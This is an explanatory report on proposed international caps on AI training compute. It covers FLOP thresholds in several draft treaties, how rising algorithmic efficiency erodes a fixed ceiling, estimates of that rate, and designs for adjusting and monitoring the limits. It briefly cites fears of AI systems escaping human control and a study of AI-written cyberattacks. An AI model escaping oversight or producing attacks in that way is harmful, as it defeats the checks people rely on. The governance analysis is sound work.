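# AI compute ceilings indexed to algorithmic efficiency or safety milestones

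## What a compute ceiling limits, and why a fixed one loosens over time

A compute ceiling is a legal limit on how much computing power anyone may put into an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on how many AI chips a country may own. A handful of research and advocacy groups have drafted international agreements around such a limit because they fear that the strongest future systems could help people build biological weapons or escape human control. Some drafts would lower the limit as better algorithms get more capability from each operation, or raise it as safety research matures. Any such agreement would depend above all on the United States, which has the most capable AI and the most chips, and on China, which comes second.

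No compute ceiling, fixed or moving, is in force anywhere. The laws that come closest use training compute to trigger extra obligations, not to ban models. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). A 2023 US executive order required reports to the government above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025).

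### The unit and the count

Developers train a model by using large numbers of chips to process text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. This work is arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. These totals are so large that people quote them in powers of ten. A limit of 10^27 FLOP allows a thousand times as much compute as a limit of 10^24.

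FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware. Pistillo and colleagues liken the compute that a job uses to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence until someone can do it safely. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, a thousand would need about twelve days, and ten thousand a little over one. Analysts also measure other chips, and mixed collections of hardware, in "H100-equivalents".

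Proposals for compute ceilings differ on what counts toward the total. The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a Future of Life Institute essay that argues for hard caps on compute, count every computation that could have changed the model's output. This includes data preparation, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and, where a small model learned from the output of a large one, the training of the large model. It excludes trial models that people inspected and threw away. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations only. Large training runs now do most of their work in 16-bit or shorter numbers, so on a literal reading the draft treaty would miss most of the arithmetic it is meant to limit. That is easy to fix, but any treaty would have to settle the definition before its ceiling meant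 anything.

### Why the drafts limit operations and not capability

The drafters are worried about capability, and MIRI concedes that a ban on dangerous capabilities would be more direct than a compute ceiling. It objects that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, and by then a dangerous model exists and may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before starting it, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the total from outside. Few companies have enough compute to matter, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists among the reasons why states could verify a rule of this kind.

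The rule makes sense only if compute at least roughly tracks capability. On average it does, since models get more capable as developers add data, parameters and training compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. But MIRI itself lists several weaknesses in using compute as a proxy. Better data or algorithms can make a model stronger than a rival that used more FLOP. The effect of compute spent after the main training phase, or while the model is answering questions, is much less well understood.

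For these reasons, Pistillo and colleagues want compute thresholds to serve as an updatable filter that picks out models for closer examination. A ceiling relies more heavily on the proxy, since a model above it never reaches that examination. MIRI replies that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and that this is a reason to set the limit low. How persuasive that is depends on how dangerous one thinks it is to train a model first and test it afterwards. Someone who thinks testing will catch a dangerous model in time has little reason to accept such a crude limit.

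### Limits on runs and limits on stocks

A run ceiling limits the FLOP that may go into any one model. A stock ceiling limits the AI chips that a country may hold or operate. Either one alone leaves a large gap. At the chip speed behind MIRI's figure, a country with a million H100-equivalents and only a run ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could complete about 85 permitted runs every day. If it instead had only a stock ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could devote all of them to a single model for a year and reach about 3 x 10^26 FLOP, three hundred times that run ceiling.

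Several drafts therefore combine limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals and finds caps on chip production in two: MIRI's agreement and a "pause button" scheme by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Aguirre adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s, on running a finished model.

The table below lists the run ceilings that these proposals name. It follows an appendix to *How to Catch a GPU* and adds Miotti's 2023 treaty.

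| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing, monitoring or other regulation from |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, draft agreement (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Miotti, draft treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP, as a starting value | 10^21 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, "pause button" (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | none listed |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025 edition) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

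Two of these rows bear Miotti's name and are easy to confuse, though their figures are a thousandfold apart. The treaty he drafted alone in 2023 starts its ban at 10^24 FLOP. The 10^27 figure that Koopmanschap and Barten list under "Miotti" comes from *A Narrow Path*, a later plan he wrote with others to keep superintelligence from being built for twenty years. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the advocacy group behind that plan, proposes requiring licences from 10^25 FLOP, which matches the table. It sets no higher FLOP threshold for a ban, but prohibits certain kinds of system, such as AI that improves other AI, regardless of the compute used. A plan with such prohibitions has less need for a low compute threshold, which may be why the ban moved from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

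The level of the ceiling determines each country's headroom, the gap between the compute it can put into a training run now and what the ceiling allows. A state that can put 10^26 FLOP into one run is a factor of ten below Aguirre's limit but a hundred times over MIRI's. MIRI intends its ceiling to be this low. A run at the ceiling would cost only around a million dollars and use less compute than DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that MIRI estimates took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP. MIRI does not think today's frontier models are dangerous in the sense it cares about, but it wants a margin because it cannot say how far above them the danger begins.

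### How a fixed ceiling drifts

All of these numbers are counts of operations, but algorithmic efficiency, the capability obtained per FLOP, rises as methods and data improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that newer data seem to show a faster decline.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency then triples every year. After one year, a developer who uses the full 10^24 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 3 x 10^24 FLOP with the algorithms available at signing. After two years, the equivalent is 9 x 10^24 FLOP. The treaty now allows models it was written to exclude, although nobody has broken or amended it.

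The quantity that grew in this example is effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. With signing day as the reference date,

effective compute after *t* years = 10^24 x 3^*t*.

By this formula, if algorithms at signing are about as efficient as DeepSeek's were, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP at first forbids anyone to repeat DeepSeek-R1. About fifteen months later, a developer could match R1 with a legal run. After a little more than six years, the ceiling allows models that would have taken 10^27 FLOP to train at signing, so the strictest proposal in the table has become as permissive as the loosest one was at the start.

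The same fixed number works differently in a law like the EU's, where it only triggers duties. More models cross the line over time, mainly because developers pay for larger runs. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Experience with these triggers is a poor guide to fixed ceilings, which permit stronger models over time.

The calculation assumes that research carries on as before. MIRI's agreement would try to prevent that by restricting research on algorithms, and its inspectors would let runs in the monitored band use only methods that predate the agreement. If this worked, the drift would slow or stop, but earlier drift would remain. MIRI expects the agreement to take one or two years to enter into force, and at a tripling a year, the drift would reach a factor of three to nine by then. Restrictions on research are also much harder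 to police than a limit on chips, because satellites can't detect algorithms.

### Two reasons to move the limit

If research does continue, the obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling in FLOP to offset the gain in efficiency. In the example, the parties would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP after two years to keep effective compute where it was. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that thresholds must fall in this way to keep covering the same dangers. But violations of a lower limit are harder to detect, because smaller runs need fewer chips. In MIRI's comparison, 100,000 chips on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a run of 10^24.

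The ceiling is meant to keep out systems that nobody can yet control. If researchers learn to control them, or to prove that a given design is safe, the old limit would withhold useful technology for no reason. The agreement could therefore set safety research or verification milestones that raise the ceiling once they are met. Aguirre's *Appendixes* allows an international agency to lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or to raise it if that is "deemed safe and advisable".

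Each remedy is reasonable alone, but together they push the FLOP ceiling in opposite directions. If *A* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has grown since signing, and *D* is the effective compute the parties will tolerate, then the ceiling in FLOP is *D*/*A*. Better algorithms lower it by raising *A*, and better safety raises it by raising *D*. Suppose two years of safety research persuade the parties to triple *D*, while *A* rises from 1 to 9. The ceiling still falls by two thirds, even for a laboratory that did everything the treaty asked. *D* would have to rise ninefold to keep the ceiling constant.

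The two terms also rest on different kinds of evidence. *A* can in principle be measured, though the measurements are disputed, while *D* is a judgement about acceptable risk. A government that wants a higher ceiling can argue either that the gain in efficiency is overstated or that the safety evidence is good enough, and it will presumably use whichever argument is stronger at the time.

China, or any trailing power, may also worry that a limit set today would lock in today's ranking. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a tally by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it attributes 1.12 million to China and another 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. A stock ceiling proportional to present holdings would preserve that disparity. A run ceiling sets the same limit for everyone, but it could also preserve a lead, because MIRI's agreement lets people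 keep using models trained before it took effect, including those above 10^24 FLOP. The country with the best models on signing day would keep them, and the other could not legally use the compute needed to match them. The trailing country could still advance as rising efficiency let it build slightly more capable models each year within the same 10^24 FLOP, but a falling ceiling is designed to cancel that gain.

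## Measuring how fast algorithms raise capability per FLOP

Setting a ceiling that falls to offset better algorithms requires a value for *A*, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since signing. In principle, the parties can calculate *A* by choosing a capability level and dividing the least training compute that reached it on signing day by the least that reaches it now. If the compute needed has fallen from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23, *A* is 10.

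Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on which models are compared. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and performed better. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about fortyfold in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of compute, but the newer model did much better on a test of general knowledge, and Epoch AI derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the compute. If progress is defined as the yearly fall in compute needed to match an earlier model,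 that comparison implies a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a figure nobody believes.

### From single pairs to a trend

Researchers therefore pool many models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early attempt in image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Epoch AI objects that the result depends on the target. Algorithms seem to have contributed little if the target is easy and nearly everything if it is hard, because early models could have reached an easy target with slightly more compute but might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one.

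For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They avoid relying on one target by fitting a scaling law for text prediction:

prediction error = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*T*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *T* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They multiply *N* and *T* by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, as though each parameter and each word contributed more every year. Training compute is roughly 6 x *N* x *T*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. Using about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved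 about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's newsletter, written by one of the people behind the 2024 estimate, concedes that this objection may be "quite a devastating rebuttal". According to the researcher Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

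A different approach starts from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Good models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, and weak models score nothing on the hard ones, so no single test covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link 38 benchmarks through the models that took several of them. Their statistical model gives every AI model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on one common scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises or falls along an S-shaped curve as the gap between them changes. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models, and then related capability to compute:

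capability = *k* x ln(training FLOP) + *q*

The term *k* is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and *q* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The average *k* was 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, with each generation trained in several sizes using the same recipe. Among the most capable models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

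Small differences in *k* change the estimated gain a lot because *k* is in an exponent. The gain is 4x a year with the *k* of Llama 2 (0.20) and 20x with that of Llama 3.1 (0.12). Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value but saw no strong reason to drop it. From the same scores, they also got 2.7x a year by estimating *k* from all models at once, and 20x with an ordinary regression on compute and date.

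MIRI returns to the simple definition and applies it at every fifth point on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of these thresholds, it draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. MIRI's full post reports slopes from 2x to 30,000x a year. The median is 16x, and an average using weights that MIRI chose by judgement is 57x, rounded to 60x in the title. A critic replied that the result was driven by two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When MIRI reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.

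MIRI's and the critic's forecasts were closer to each other than their argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP to train. Both sides were asked how little compute would achieve roughly the same score a year later. MIRI's answer implies a twentyfold fall in compute. The critic's implies about a thirteenfold fall, though the critic warned that this kind of forecast overstates real progress.

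A later Epoch AI newsletter post reviews the MIRI analysis along with the others and estimates algorithmic progress at 10x a year, including post-training (the further training of a finished base model). It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023, before post-training | 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x as published; 1.5x to 64x with later data |
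| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 linked benchmarks, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around an overall view of 20x |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges in the first row are 95% intervals, and those in the last two rows are 80% intervals. The range for Ho, Denain and colleagues spans the intervals of the three Llama generations.

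### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 3x and 60x arises because the studies measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developers get with a given amount of compute because their methods improved. Catch-up should be faster, since followers know the capability is possible, can often read how the leaders achieved it, and can learn directly from the leaders' models.

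For a ceiling far below the largest existing models, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, catch-up is the more relevant rate, because the worry is that a legal run will soon match a model that would be illegal to train. But catch-up depends on having stronger models to copy from. If the treaty worked, nobody would train new ones, and developers under the ceiling would eventually run out of things to copy from the old ones. A catch-up rate from 2023–2025, when the leaders were pulling ahead every few months, would then be too high.

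In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger, stronger one, and usually count only the small model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation lets developers reproduce existing capabilities with little additional compute, but it does not let them exceed the teacher's capabilities.

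Distillation also risks double counting. If a treaty counted the teacher's compute toward a distilled model's total, as Aguirre proposes, and included distilled models in its efficiency index, a distilled model trained with little compute would exceed the ceiling while lowering it for everyone else. Excluding these models is hard because companies seldom disclose whether they distilled a model. In the linked-benchmark data, excluding known distilled models only changes the estimate from 5x to 6x.

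Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms in the narrow sense. At 10x a year, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought about a millionfold improvement, but Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs are too similar for that to be plausible. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes most of the progress to the shift from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares model recipes from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and training text collections from 2019 to 2025, and credits the text with most of the gain. Patel and Han add that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

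The choice of benchmark also affects the estimates. MIRI's index includes tests of software tool use, which hardly any developers trained models for two years earlier, so old models look weak on it and progress looks fast. Developers may also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that the leading companies publicize with scores on other benchmarks. Models did slightly better on the publicized ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

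Even estimates that agree may not support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three widely quoted figures of between 3x and 4x a year: the 2024 estimate from text prediction, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate from the falling price of running models. That price could keep falling 3x a year while the compute needed for training fell much faster, or hardly at all.

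### Gains that depend on the size of the run

All these estimates treat progress as one multiplier that applies to small and large runs alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than half. Together, the innovations gave a 7.9x gain, well short of the 21.7x expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total stayed below 100x, while the trend in the 2024 study implies 22,000x over the same period.

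They attribute most of the gap to the largest improvements having a greater effect in larger runs. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, then replaced it. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was about 8x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a higher one, and it was still growing. Extrapolated to 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the advantage becomes 352x. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes another 3.7x, and everything else contributes 2.6x. Together, these factors multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations may give only a 20x gain.

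The 352x figure comes from one study whose largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so it depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The study stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Epoch AI adds that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Still, there is no strong evidence that progress is the same at every scale, because the linked-benchmark study assumes this and lacked the data to test it.

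If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a treaty that adjusts several thresholds by a single index would set some of them wrongly. In MIRI's draft, an index based on efficiency gains at the ceiling would lower the monitoring threshold too far, because small runs gained less.

Historical rates would also mislead because they come from years when the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold annually, and part of the measured progress came from applying old inventions at ever larger scale. Under a fixed ceiling, runs would stop growing and that part of the progress would stop too, even if compute caps did not dramatically slow the discovery of new methods, as Barnett (2025) expects in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. A treaty that kept lowering its limit at the historical rate would therefore offset some gains that developers under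 the ceiling had not received.

The measured growth rate also depends on the baseline. For example, a series of ever larger Transformers might all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is a constant 2x relative to an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, so a treaty would have to name its reference model, and one from the date of signing makes more sense than one from 2012.

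### What training compute leaves out

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Much recent progress came after this phase. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of OpenAI's gains came from post-training. If so, an inspector who watched only pre-training would have seen no change while the models became far more capable.

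An index can in principle include post-training by adding its FLOP to the total, but companies publish little about it. MIRI leaves it out because it assumes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in its data, though not for Grok 4. The only growth rate for post-training that Epoch AI found is 3x a year, which appears without explanation in Anthropic's safety policy.

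Compute used while a model is answering is a harder problem. Reasoning models work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early ones gained as much from this as they would have from about ten times more pre-training compute. MIRI tests each model at its highest reasoning setting, so some of what it records as training efficiency comes from extra compute at run time. In its Alibaba example, the newer model took much less compute to train but more to run, because it wrote far longer answers.

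MIRI thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk because running costs are small next to a serious attacker's budget. It cites a study in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Its critic argues that running costs are large enough to matter for the most demanding tasks. The distinction is important for a treaty that also limits how fast people may run models, as Aguirre's does, because part of the measured gain would fall under that limit instead.

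Tools can raise capability without any change to the model. A model may pass a benchmark task it would otherwise fail if a program lets it search files, run code and try again after a mistake. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude systems that developers tuned with such tools for one benchmark, so that the scores better reflect the models themselves. This is sensible for research, but a regulator concerned with what people can do with a model would also want to know about the tools.

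### Three years of compounding

If a treaty starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and lowers it at a fixed annual rate taken from the literature, after three years the choice of rate matters far more than the starting value. The last column below is based on the H100 speed used in MIRI's estimates.

| Yearly gain assumed | Ceiling divided by | New ceiling in FLOP | Time for one H100 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
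| 3x | 27 | 3.7 x 10^22 | 14 months |
| 6x | 216 | 4.6 x 10^21 | 54 days |
| 16x | 4,096 | 2.4 x 10^20 | 3 days |
| 60x | 216,000 | 4.6 x 10^18 | 80 minutes |

At 6x, the ban threshold falls below the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft. At 60x, the ban covers runs that a single chip could finish in a few hours. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 x 10^19 FLOP, more than eight times the 60x ceiling.

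Nobody has good reason to expect gains of 60x a year for three years, and MIRI doesn't forecast them. But mistaking 3x for 16x, or the reverse, is entirely possible. If the parties assume 3x a year and the true rate is 16x, legal runs after three years will have about 150 times the effective compute they meant to allow. The reverse error would set the ceiling about 150 times too low and ban a great deal of harmless work.

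### Definitions that a rule could use

The easiest rule to write would divide the compute ceiling by a fixed number, such as three, each year. Governments and companies could plan for it, and nobody would need to measure algorithmic progress. But the ceiling would not adjust if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected after signing.

A rule could instead define the index as the compute needed to train a model to a stated error in predicting a stated body of text. An agency could repeat this measurement on its own hardware. The index would not capture gains from post-training, run-time compute or tools. If the agency trained every model on the same text, the index would also exclude gains from better data, which may be the largest part of the total.

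Benchmarks come closer to measuring what the parties care about. The index could be the least compute with which any known model reaches a given score on a frozen set of tests, with a fixed allowance of run-time compute and tools. This would include the effects of data, distillation and post-training. But it would depend on a single record-holding model and an honest figure for that model's training compute, and it would miss any better model that a state kept secret. Linking many benchmarks on one scale makes the index less dependent on any single test and keeps it usable after some tests become too easy. The parties would then have to settle the value of *k* and the list of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the underlying answers stay the same.

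The most defensible definition for a low ceiling is probably a controlled comparison like the one Gundlach and colleagues ran. An agency would train a model at the ceiling with the best recipe from signing day, then train smaller ones with the best recipe it now knows until one of them matched it. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is *A* at the ceiling. Repeating the comparison at smaller sizes would give a separate index for the monitoring threshold. This test would also miss unpublished methods, but a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the parties could at least reduce the test's uncertainty by paying for more runs. At 10^27 FLOP, runs would cost around a thousand times as much, and the agency would have to extrapolate from small ones, which would bring back the uncertainty about scale.

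## Ceilings that fall as algorithms improve

The simplest rule for a falling ceiling divides the starting limit by the efficiency index, *A*:

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / *A*(*t*)

Here *C*(0) is the ceiling at signing and *C*(*t*) is the ceiling *t* years later. If algorithms become five times as efficient, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP falls to 2 x 10^23. A developer who trains up to the new limit with the new methods should get a model about as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP at signing.

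The equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores leads to the same rule. It treats capability as the sum of a compute term and *q*, the quality of algorithms and data. A fixed ceiling limits only the compute term, so permitted capability rises with *q*. To keep permitted capability constant, the ceiling must fall enough to reduce the compute term by as much as *q* has risen.

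In practice the sum would stay only roughly constant, because the index would miss some gains, such as those from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips.

The parties also can't adjust a treaty continuously. If they reviewed the ceiling once a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, permitted effective compute would climb from 10^24 to 3 x 10^24 FLOP before each cut brought it back. At 16x a year, it would reach 1.6 x 10^25. To stay below 10^24 all year, the parties would have to set each ceiling at the level they expected the index to require twelve months later, which would make them depend on a forecast as well as a measurement.

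### Three designs

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty leaves the most to be decided later. Under Article III, the member states meet in Geneva a year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the ban threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Article X adds the lower threshold, for regulation, to the agenda. The text notes that dangerous systems will take less compute as algorithms and prompting methods improve, but it gives no formula, so the member states could cut the limit by any amount or not at all. Article VI would give this job to an international agency, although it commits states only to negotiate in good faith about creating one.

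Lowering the ceiling also exposes a drafting problem in the treaty. Article II covers possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them. Suppose a company legally trains a model with 8 x 10^23 FLOP in the first year, and the conference then lowers the ceiling to 3.3 x 10^23 to offset a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Read literally, the treaty would make the company give up its model, although newer and more capable ones would be legal. The drafters could fix this by judging each model against the ceiling in force when its developer trained it.

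*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), the "pause button" proposal, comes closer to specifying a trigger. Its low-tech option is an expert panel that meets regularly to revise the limit, backed by regulators with the power to act quickly. The proposal cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

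The panel still has to choose a number, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose basing it on capability tests. They reject such tests as the basis for the ban itself because testers can miss dangers they didn't think to look for. But a broad set of tests could show how much compute a given level of performance now takes. When a model reaches that level with less compute than the previous best, the panel can adjust the ceiling. For example, if a certain set of scores took 10^25 FLOP at signing and a new model achieves them with 4 x 10^24, then *A* is 2.5 and the ceiling falls to 4 x 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A factor-of-two margin would lower the ceiling to 2 x 10^24. They leave the choice of tests to further research.

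This trigger responds to what developers achieve, so it adjusts to sudden jumps in efficiency better than an annual meeting does. But the ceiling falls only after someone has trained the more efficient model and disclosed how much compute it took. A laboratory that announces a better method would lower its own limit, so it has a good reason not to announce one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's agreement article by article. The agreement has the most developed procedure and avoids the counting problem in Miotti's treaty. Each operation counts at its 16-bit equivalent or in the format used, whichever gives the higher total, so developers can't escape the limit by using number formats with fewer bits.

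The agreement sets a main ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them free to download. Governments can't stop people from using these, but they might stop anyone from making large changes to them. The lower limit would also have to fall as post-training methods improved. It would need its own index because pre-training and post-training may improve at different rates.

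An agency called the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to the thresholds. The United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council above it, can each veto them. If delay would pose a security risk, the agency's head can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Even if efficiency improved 16x a year, it would rise by only about a quarter in that time. A veto would matter more, because the old threshold would stay in place while the capability achievable under it rose every month. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it resists short-term pressure to relax the limits, but the rule also makes the limits equally hard to tighten.

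| Draft | Who changes the ceiling | When | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Conference of member states, later an agency | Review at least once a year | Judgement, with no formula |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Expert panel and regulators | At regular meetings, or when a model matches earlier performance with less compute | Broad capability tests and a safety margin |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | At any time; emergency changes last thirty days | Tests of models from monitored runs |

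None of the three makes *C*(0)/*A*(*t*) binding. In each, people look at the evidence and then decide. This is sensible because estimates of *A* vary widely, but it also means the ceiling might not fall when it should.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Such a limit would need no efficiency index because better algorithms would not loosen it. On a fixed text, a given perplexity means the same predictive ability however much compute the developer used to reach it. Developers could measure perplexity during a run and stop before passing the limit. But inspectors can't work it out by counting chips, and it reflects little of what post-training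 or tools add. Pachocki named neither a starting value nor a date.

### Why MIRI starts at 10^24

Developers use scaling laws to forecast how a large model will perform from the results of small ones. MIRI gives two reasons why treaty drafters can't use these laws to find the compute at which danger begins. Scaling laws predict error on text, which someone would then have to translate into real-world abilities. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

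MIRI therefore calls its thresholds a gamble. The parties would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. They would also be betting that illicit research won't later make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody would monitor runs below that level.

Scher and colleagues look to arms control for precedents. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set limits below what states already had, so the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These precedents support using a numerical limit, but a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy in any year, while a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year as algorithms improve, so a compute limit would have to be lowered over time to keep its meaning.

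### Monitored runs as a measuring instrument

The band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is meant both to catch dangerous runs and to inform revisions to the thresholds. Before training in this band, a developer must give the technical body all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. The agency can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and Article XIII lets it test them to decide whether a revision is needed.

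The agency would know the methods, compute and result of every such run, which is what it needs to calculate *A*. Researchers today have much poorer data. The runs would also lie just below the ceiling, so the agency would not have to extrapolate from much smaller ones. It could also retest old models, in case a new prompting method had made them much more capable.

However, monitoring has a serious limitation, because the agency would see gains from permitted methods but miss those from secret research. Monitored runs may use only approved techniques, so a team with a forbidden method would not bring it to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues claim only that monitoring would keep the agency "(somewhat) up to date".

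The agency might also miss discoveries made with little compute. According to Barnett, the experiments in the paper that introduced FlashAttention, a method that makes Transformers run faster, took about 6 x 10^20 FLOP in total. That is less than a tenth of the reporting threshold for a single run.

### Holding efficiency still

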